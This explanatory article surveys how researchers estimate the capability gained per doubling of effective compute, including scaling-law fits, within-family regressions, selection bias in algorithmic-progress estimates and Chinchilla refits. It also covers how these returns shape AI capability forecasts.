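# Capability gained per doubling of effective compute: how it is measured, whether it is stable, and what it does to forecasts

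## What is the return per doubling of compute, and what do forecasters use it for?

The return per doubling of compute is the gain in an AI model's measured capability that comes from doubling the compute behind it. Forecasters use it to convert projections of compute into projections of capability. They can project compute with some confidence because companies announce their data centres years ahead and researchers keep records of how much computation past models took.

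The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much, for GPT-4, released in 2023. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

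Developers also need less training compute each year to reach a given capability, a trend called algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Later papers estimated faster progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated a doubling about every nine months, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated one about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Algorithmic progress includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms, and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI argued in 2026 that data may even account for most of the gain.

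Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while efficiency grew 25-fold, and multiplied these to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They meant effective compute to represent the compute needed to match the models of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas.

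### Four measures of capability

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers commonly use four stand-ins. One is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. Lower loss is better, but no amount of compute can reduce it below a certain floor. Another is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right.

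The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, into a single scale. Each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks, so a high score on a harder benchmark counts for more.

The time horizon is a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time humans take. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the AI can do, measured in human working time. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

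### The decomposition

Write C for training compute, A for the efficiency multiplier from algorithms and data, and Y for capability on some measure that is always positive, such as the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, begin with the assumption that capability depends on effective compute and nothing else:

Y = F(A × C)

Here F can be any smooth function. The chain rule gives the change in Y over time:

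dY/dt = F′(AC) × (A × dC/dt + C × dA/dt)

Now take the product AC outside the bracket. What stays inside is (dC/dt)/C plus (dA/dt)/A, which are the growth rates of log C and log A. Dividing both sides by Y leaves

growth of log Y = ε × (growth of log C + growth of log A), with ε = AC × F′(AC) / F(AC)

The factor ε is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in capability for a one percent change in effective compute. It is the slope of capability against effective compute on a graph with logarithmic axes.

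This derivation depends mainly on algorithms and compute entering as a product. If they entered separately, each would have its own elasticity, and a forecaster would have to estimate both. The elasticity for compute is easier to estimate, because researchers can measure how capability rises with compute within a model family, meaning models of different sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. If only the product matters, the slope they find also holds for algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relies on this step.

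Effective compute involves an assumption only when the same A is used at every level of compute, because at any one level A is by definition the compute saved. On a graph of capability against log compute, the assumption is that each improvement shifts every point on the curve left by the same distance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this fails for changes of method that save more compute at larger scale. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, adds that effective compute blurs the difference between reaching an existing capability with less compute and making a new one reachable, but it keeps the concept as a useful enough simplification.

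If F is smooth, it has a slope at every point, so the identity holds at each moment whatever the shape of F. A constant ε requires the much stronger condition that F is a power law, Y = k × (AC)^ε, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A forecaster doesn't need to assume a power law to describe a single past year, but does need to assume one to carry today's ε forward to 2030.

The equation also has no term for anything besides A and C. Bengio and colleagues note that models do better on hard problems when they spend more compute on answering. A forecaster who calculates A as whatever compute doesn't explain will count these gains as algorithmic progress.

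### Converting between units

Papers report the return in several forms, which can be converted into one another if the elasticity ε is constant. Doubling effective compute then multiplies capability by 2^ε, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^ε. The elasticity is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the multiple per doubling, or the base-10 logarithm of the multiple per tenfold increase. Doubling capability takes 1/ε doublings of effective compute.

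| Elasticity | Multiple per doubling | Multiple per tenfold increase | Doublings of effective compute needed to double capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 4 |
| 0.454 | 1.37 | 2.84 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 0.5 |

On an index such as the ECI, each doubling of effective compute adds a fixed number of points. If the index equals b + k × ln(AC), each doubling of AC adds 0.69 × k points and each tenfold increase adds 2.30 × k. Confusing natural with base-10 logarithms puts the answer off by a factor of 2.3, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

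### A worked example

Suppose that each year developers quadruple their training compute and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, or about 3.8 doublings. Training compute contributes 2 of these and algorithms contribute about 1.8 (log₂ 3.5 ≈ 1.81).

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the elasticity of the time horizon at 0.454, using two families of open-weight models. At that value, each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 0.454 of a doubling. With 3.8 doublings of effective compute per year, the horizon would double about 1.7 times a year (3.8 × 0.454), or once every 7 months or so.

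Seven months is also the doubling time that METR first measured, for models from 2019 to 2025. This match doesn't test the method, because the figure of 3.5 was itself calculated from the observed growth of the horizon, using the same identity. Whitfill and colleagues divided that growth by 0.454, subtracted the growth of compute, and took the remainder as algorithmic progress. Their 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

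Newer measurements fit these inputs less well. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days for models since 2023. The faster pace is about 2.8 horizon doublings a year, which would require an elasticity of about 0.73 if effective compute doubled 3.8 times a year. If the elasticity stayed at 0.454, effective compute would have to double about six times a year. With compute still quadrupling each year, algorithms would then have to improve about 18-fold a year. We cannot tell from the horizon alone which of these happened.

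### What forecasters do with the return

The simplest use of the return per doubling is to project capability from growth in inputs. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Together these make 3.3 to 4.9 doublings of effective compute a year. At an elasticity of 0.454, the time horizon would double every 5.4 to 8 months. Bengio and colleagues extend the observed trend in task length directly instead of making this calculation, and project tasks of several days by 2030.

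Direct extrapolation is simpler and needs no estimate of the return, but it can't account for a change in the inputs. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year while algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, effective compute doubles 2.8 times a year, and the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 7 months to a little over 9. It lengthens further if algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the rate of algorithmic progress, and the doubling time becomes 14 months. Using OpenAI's own projections of its spending, they expect AI to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, while the simple trend gives 2029.

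Cunningham and colleagues use the return to study whether AI systems that help with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, this depends on the product of three quantities: how much algorithmic progress extra research effort brings, how much research effort extra AI capability adds, and how much capability extra algorithmic efficiency yields. The last is the return, expressed as an elasticity. If the product exceeds 1, progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. They set the return to research effort at about 1 and the elasticity of capability at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They infer that it has raised it by about 9 percent in the period since coding agents appeared.

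### Why the return depends on the scale

The elasticities of 6.5 and 0.454 are in different units, so the fourteenfold ratio between them is misleading. The ECI has no true zero, which makes a percentage change in it meaningless, and Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. On that definition, an elasticity of 6.5 means that each doubling of effective compute adds 6.5 × 0.69, or about 4.5, ECI points. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. By that rough conversion, 4.5 points equal a time-horizon elasticity of about 0.9. This is about twice 0.454, and only that twofold difference needs to be explained by data or methods.

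The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which laid the statistical basis for the ECI, found that the best models had improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. It also fitted a formula linking that scale to METR's measure, time horizon = exp(3.69 × capility − 4.58). Under this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, so a one-hour horizon would grow to 7.6 hours after one year, 58 after two and 440 after three. The same progress is therefore linear in index units, exponential in hours, and linear again when counted in doublings of the time horizon.

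In the same paper, a model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A capability gain that raises a score from 50 to 60 percent would raise a score of 95 percent to only about 96.6 percent. Someone tracking only that benchmark would conclude that returns had fallen sharply, even though each doubling of compute still added as much to the index as before.

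Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI fixed the zero and unit of its index by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. It calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing between models depends on the assumed logistic curve, and a different S-shaped curve would space them somewhat differently. The time horizon has a real zero and a familiar unit, but nothing shows that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable in any wider sense.

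Some results do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Since ε multiplies the growth of compute and the growth of algorithms alike, compute's share of the progress in the worked example is 2 doublings out of 3.8, a little over half, whether capability is measured in hours, index points or percent correct. The condition of Cunningham and colleagues does not depend on the scale either. For example, squaring the capability measure would double the elasticity of capability to algorithms and halve the elasticity of research effort to capability, leaving their product unchanged. Comparisons of slopes depend more on the scale. If the ECI rises twice as fast after some date as before it, that ratio stays the same when the index's zero or unit changes, but not when capability is measured in hours instead of points.

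## How can the return be measured when compute and algorithms improve together?

The return per doubling is hard to measure because compute and methods have improved over the same years. A leading model from 2025 had more training compute than one from 2023, and its developer also had better algorithms and data. The slope of capability against training compute across all models therefore overstates the return, because it includes gains that came from better methods. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several values of the return fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

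Four hypothetical models illustrate the difficulty. One is released each year, with four times the training compute of the previous model (two doublings) and a score 12 points higher on some index. In the last two columns, each sum lists the gain from compute first and the gain from algorithms second.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Score | Return of 4 points per doubling, algorithms 2× better each year | Return of 2 points per doubling, algorithms 16× better each year |
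|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 112 | 100 + 8 + 4 | 100 + 4 + 8 |
| R | 2 | 16 | 124 | 100 + 16 + 8 | 100 + 8 + 16 |
| S | 3 | 64 | 136 | 100 + 24 + 12 | 100 + 12 + 24 |

Both accounts match every score exactly. So does any other return below 6 points, as long as the return times the yearly doublings of effective compute equals 12. A line fitted to scores and compute alone has a slope of 6 points per doubling, which equals the true return only if algorithms didn't improve at all. The two accounts give different forecasts once the inputs change. If developers stopped adding compute while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, scores would rise by 4 points a year under the 4-point return and by 8 under the 2-point return.

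We can tell which return is right by adding a fifth model. Suppose the developer of S also trains a small model in year 3, using the same methods but a sixteenth of the compute, which is four fewer doublings. The small model should score 120 if the return is 4 points per doubling and 128 if it is 2. Each remedy that researchers use depends on finding some version of this fifth model.

The bias also appears in real data. In their 2025 paper on the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues found a slope about 30 percent steeper across all models than within model families. With the steeper slope, they estimated algorithmic progress at 2.7× a year instead of 6×.

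### Comparing models within a family

The return can be measured within a model family, where models share the same algorithms but are trained with different amounts of compute. It is the gain in capability per doubling of compute across the family. The developer's skill relative to other laboratories doesn't affect this estimate, because it is the same for every model in the family.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute for two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points. Each combination of family and benchmark had its own constant, but all shared one slope. The constants absorb differences in level between combinations, so only differences between model sizes within a family determine the slope. The slope accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after fitting the constants.

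The main weakness is that few model families are suitable. Whitfill and colleagues had two and warned against generalising from them. Ho and colleagues had three for their index, all from Meta, with four models each. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress ranged from 4× to 20× a year depending on which family they used. They were suspicious of Llama 3.1, the family that gave 20×, but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. None of these families comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which rarely publish the training compute of their models.

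Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also distorts the measured return. Researchers usually count only the small model's own compute, so it scores higher than that compute would predict, and the slope measured across the model family is too shallow. In the invented example, suppose the true return is 4 points per doubling, but the small version of S is distilled and scores 128 instead of 120. A researcher would infer a return of 2 points per doubling, and algorithmic progress of 16× a year instead of 2×.

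Real effects can be this large. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Training a smaller model on text written by a larger one has a similar effect.

Researchers can exclude distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did for their main estimate, but developers often don't say which models they distilled. Ho and colleagues could use the Qwen 2.5 family only when they included distilled models, while Whitfill and colleagues treat it as having minimal distillation. Their elasticity of 0.454 comes from Qwen 2.5 and one other family. If the smaller Qwen 2.5 models did learn from larger ones, the true elasticity is probably higher.

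Comparing models within a family can also understate the return to compute if they were all trained on the same data. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same body of text. A model's error has one part that shrinks with more parameters and another that shrinks with more data. When only the parameters grow, the second part stays the same, so each further increase in size brings a smaller gain. The curve of capability against compute then levels off at the largest sizes, even if the return would have held steady had the data grown too. Frontier developers have probably kept data and parameters closer to a constant ratio, so this levelling off may not apply to them.

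Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a published formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters and data. They calculated each model's expected loss, then found the least compute that could reach it with the best split between parameters and data. With this adjusted compute on the horizontal axis, the shared slope explained 94.9 percent of the variation. Some levelling off remained, so the shared data set may not fully explain it.

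### Adding a time trend

A researcher who wants to use many more models can put the release date into the regression:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b × (years since a start date)

Here k is the return, and b is the yearly capability gain at fixed compute. Dividing b by k gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so underestimating k means overestimating the rate of algorithmic progress.

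This works only if some models have unusual compute for their year. In the invented table, compute rises steadily with the date, so no regression can separate the two. Real data sets do contain small recent models. In *revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2022 computer-vision study, one of the study's authors wrote that more models with unusual compute for their date would help substantially. The author added that running such models specially isn't a clean solution, because techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down.

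Ho and colleagues ran this regression on their index as a check. It gave algorithmic progress of about 20× a year, compared with 6× from the family method, which implies a return roughly a quarter lower. They trust the regression less because algorithmic improvements and compute growth are so closely correlated.

The best-known estimate of this kind is the 2024 paper on language models by Ho and colleagues. They started from the same type of formula for loss as the Chinchilla law, with N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of training data:

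L = E + a / (N_eff)^α + b / (D_eff)^β

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

E is the floor on loss, t is the time in years since a reference date, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. Better methods have the same effect as multiplying the parameters N and the data D by factors that grow exponentially with time, at rates g_N and g_D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D.

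They fitted about 90 versions of this model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. In their preferred version, the data term falls by 0.038 a year on a logarithmic scale and the exponent β is 0.030. Dividing the first by the second gives g_D = 1.27, so a given amount of data went about 3.5 times as far each year. The parameter side contributed almost nothing, but the split between parameters and data was very uncertain, and only their combined effect was reasonably stable. Across all versions, the combined effect gave the eight-month doubling time mentioned earlier, or roughly 3× a year.

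The uncertainty around that figure later grew. The original interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. With updated data, the interval became 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5× to 64× a year, around the same central estimate. Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but Epoch AI says it changed the numbers very little.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more serious objection to the model itself. The formula assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good software at any moment. Whitfill adds a term for each laboratory's lead or lag and works out the bias from omitting it. If laboratories with better methods also use more data or compute, the regression attributes the benefit of those methods to scale. It then overestimates the return and underestimates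 algorithmic progress. If laboratories with better methods use smaller models, the errors are reversed.

In the invented data, suppose the true return is 2 points per doubling and algorithms improve 16× a year, but the small model in year 3 comes from a weaker laboratory whose methods are two doublings behind. The model then scores 124 instead of 128, and a regression on compute and date gives a return of 3 points and algorithmic progress of only 4× a year. If the laboratory were two doublings ahead instead, the model would score 132, and the regression would give 1 point and about 1,000× a year.

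Whitfill sees arguments for bias in either direction. Firms with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, but a firm with better algorithms may be able to lead the market without scaling up as much. To estimate the size of the bias, he simulated data using the real dates and data set sizes from the 2024 paper, with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The regression gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between data set size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

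He also compared the fitted exponent, β, with experiments. β is about 0.37 in controlled training runs, which hold the algorithms fixed, but roughly 0.04 in the 2024 paper. The growth rate of efficiency is a ratio with β in the denominator, so he suggested as a first pass that the rate might be overstated by a factor of nine. Correcting for that would turn 3× a year into about 13 percent a year.

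That factor of nine is weak evidence, as Whitfill acknowledges, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of compute in their data, where scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar slopes. Their preferred version also sets the floor E to zero, and a power law fitted to total loss is flatter than one fitted to the part above the floor. They got similar exponents when they put the floor back, but they could not estimate the floor well from their data. The simulation is the stronger part of the objection, since it shows that even a moderate correlation can change the answer severalfold.

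The assumption of equal quality is hard to defend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The post's author replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Whether or not this explains the gap, software quality differed about tenfold between laboratories.

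In an essay for Epoch AI in early 2026, Anson Ho accepted the point, calling the assumption of equal quality "clearly false" and the objection potentially devastating for his own paper. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches give similar answers. In one of his examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test despite using the same training compute. To convert that gap in scores into a compute multiple, he uses the slope of scores against training compute across successive GPT models, but their methods improved along with their compute. The slope is therefore probably too steep, which would make his estimate of 2× to 5× a year too low.

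A regression can allow for differences between laboratories by giving each its own constant. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). After allowing for the developer and the release period, they found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, or about 0.24 per doubling.

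A constant for each developer answers only part of Whitfill's objection. It removes lasting differences between developers, but Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within them. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If developers save their best methods for their largest models, the estimated return is still too high. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because many of the 809 models are modified versions of 211 base models. When a developer trained a model on the output of a larger teacher model, the teacher's compute isn't counted, so the gain is attributed to the developer's own efficiency.

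For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on rough compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They compare frontier models from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which they estimate used about 5,000 times as much compute. They also find GPT-4.5 unusually inefficient for its compute, as would happen if the estimate were too high. If GPT-4.5's compute were overestimated tenfold, compute's contribution to the gap between the two models would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 log-odds. Their broad conclusion that scale matters most at the frontier held when they left out the LifeArchitect.ai figures, but this also removed the large proprietary models whose compute is most uncertain.

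A time trend can mislead even with perfect data on every laboratory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* considers a case in which the field changes its method once, in 2018, and the change saves ten times as much compute at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. The regression would show steady algorithmic progress over those seven years, even though no algorithm improved after the 2018 change.

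### Retraining old and new recipes

Whitfill proposes two ways to avoid the selection problem. One is to find an event that changed how much compute a laboratory used without affecting the quality of its methods. A delayed delivery of chips might qualify. The other is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses how much compute each recipe gets. If each recipe is trained at several sizes, the slope of its curve measures the return to compute, and the gap between the curves measures the gain from better methods.

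*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports such an experiment with a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models), an early-style Transformer, and an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each design so that poor settings wouldn't handicap the older ones. The two Transformers had nearly the same slope, so a single return describes both. The LSTM's slope was shallower, and its disadvantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became more demanding.

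Retraining also shows whether the gains from separate changes multiply when the changes are combined. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold improvement when they combined the changes. Testing improvements one at a time and multiplying the results can therefore give an estimate that is far too high.

The drawback of these experiments is their small scale. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. To explain progress up to 2023, the researchers extended their curves to about 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI's Anson Ho describes as an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, and they don't test improvements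 in data. They measure loss, so a forecaster who wants the return in benchmark scores or hours of work still has to convert the results.

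## How far does each doubling lower a model's loss?

Researchers know the return per doubling best for loss, because most controlled training experiments measure loss. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of a model family. The usual unit of loss is the nat. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of picking the next token from e² (about 7.4) equally likely options.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a plain power law:

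L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute, split optimally between model size and training text, and C₀ is a constant. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or 0.966, a cut of 3.4 percent. The formula has no floor, so the cut applies to the whole loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening across eight orders of magnitude of compute, but noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

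### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with three terms:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. These two terms together make up the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

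To get the return to compute, we need the best split between N and D. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so at a fixed budget a model with 1 percent more parameters gets about 1 percent less data. The extra parameters lower the loss in proportion to α × A / N^α, and the missing data raises it in proportion to β × B / D^β. At the best split these are equal:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, which means they shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates require α × a = β × (1 − a). This gives a = β / (α + β), and so

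reducible loss ∝ C^−s, with s = αβ / (α + β)

With the published exponents, the compute exponent s is 0.154, so each doubling of compute lowers the reducible loss by about 10 percent. s is about half of α or β because the added compute is split between more parameters and more data.

The two laws also imply different ways to spend compute. For a tenfold larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both about equally. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises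 later reanalyses, which traced the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute and to how they tuned their smaller models. The paper's own checks supported the Chinchilla recommendation.

### Why the refit differs

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the same formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a figure in the 2022 paper. The new exponents imply a return of about 12 percent per doubling.

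They found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical data set. Their fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. The original team confirmed this. The early stop also explains the very narrow confidence intervals in the 2022 paper, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify.

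The table compares the refit with the unrounded original values. The return, and the figures for Chinchilla, follow from the formulas above.

| | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent s | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss per doubling | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Reducible loss of Chinchilla | 0.227 | 0.157 |
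| Gain from the next doubling, in nats | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit is more credible because it fits the recovered points better and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter matches both the results of the other two methods in the 2022 paper and the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. Its exponents have standard errors of 0.02 each, and raising or lowering both by that much changes the return only to 12.2 or 11.0 percent, respectively.

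The refit has the higher percentage return but the smaller gain in nats, because its floor is higher and less of Chinchilla's loss counts as reducible. A percentage return on reducible loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the floor.

### From percentages to absolute loss

Under the refit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974 nats, of which 1.817 is floor. If developers keep doubling compute and always split it in the best way, the loss falls like this:

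| Doublings beyond Chinchilla | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 1.974 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.084 | 1.902 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 6.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.013 | 1.830 | 0.002 |

Each doubling removes 11.6 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so the reduction per doubling, measured in nats, halves every 5.6 doublings. Whether these smaller reductions matter less in practice depends on how loss relates to task performance.

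The floor also explains most of the gap between this return and that of Kaplan and colleagues. Ignoring the minus sign, the elasticity of total loss equals s times the reducible share of the loss. At Chinchilla's scale that share is 8 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.014. At around 10²⁰ FLOP, within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the refit gives a share of 28 percent, and the elasticity equals their 0.050. Their law is thus a reasonable local description of a curve that later flattens. But if Chinchilla's loss kept falling by the 3.4 percent per doubling that their law implies, it would drop below the refitted floor within three doublings.

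The floor itself is uncertain, because no model has come close enough to it to show where it lies. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the Chinchilla formula by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. With k below 1, extra data helps a large model more than the Chinchilla law predicts. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same interaction between model size and data in separate training runs.

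On Farseer, a published set of about 400 runs, Videau and colleagues estimated k at 0.41 and the loss floor at 0.03, compared with a floor of 0.45 under the Chinchilla form. In their form, the compute exponent becomes k × αβ / (α + β). Their fitted values imply that one doubling of compute cuts the loss above the floor by 8.4 percent under the Chinchilla form, but by 4.9 percent under theirs. Both forms fit the runs almost perfectly. Videau and colleagues explain that the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor. For forecasting, the predicted total loss at a given compute is therefore more reliable than the percentage cut in the loss above the floor.

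### Models trained on more data than is optimal

Developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This overtraining wastes some training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute to run.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested what overtraining does to the return. They trained 104 models on three data sets, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. Assuming α = β, they rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

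L = E + (a × M^s + b × M^−s) × C^−s

Here a and b are constants, and s equals α/2. M appears only in the bracket, so overtraining raises the curve without changing its exponent. Their measurements were consistent with the formula, with models of different M falling on nearly parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If a developer keeps M constant while scaling up, each doubling still removes the same share of reducible loss, even when M is far from optimal. Whitfill and colleagues rely on this to argue that models in a trend need not be compute-optimal, as long as they all depart from the optimum to the same degree.

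When M varies between models, their raw compute is no longer comparable. The remedy, which Whitfill and colleagues applied to their two model families, is to use the compute-optimal equivalent, the least compute that would reach the same loss. For a model whose parameters and data imply a reducible loss of R, the refit gives, with Chinchilla as the reference point,

equivalent compute ≈ 5.88 × 10²³ × (0.1567 / R)^5.61

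where 5.61 is 1/s. Take two models with a nominal 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives their training data as 2 trillion and 6 trillion tokens.

| | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 286 | 857 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Reducible loss R | 0.248 | 0.226 |
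| Equivalent compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²² |
| Share of compute kept | 54% | 30% |

Gemma 7B used three times as much compute, or 1.6 doublings more, but its equivalent compute is only 0.75 of a doubling higher. If the models differed only in data, dividing the gain in capability by raw doublings would give less than half the true gain per doubling. Training on too little data also wastes compute. By the same formula, Gopher's equivalent compute is only about half of what DeepMind used to train it.

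The conversion is least reliable for heavily overtrained models. Videau and colleagues used low-compute Farseer runs to predict the loss of higher-compute ones with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla form was off by 1.9 percent on average, and Videau and colleagues' own form by 0.4 percent. At the scale of Llama 2 7B, a doubling lowers total loss by about 1.4 percent, so an error of 1.9 percent would exceed the whole correction. Errors shared by a whole model family matter less, because they barely affect the family's slope.

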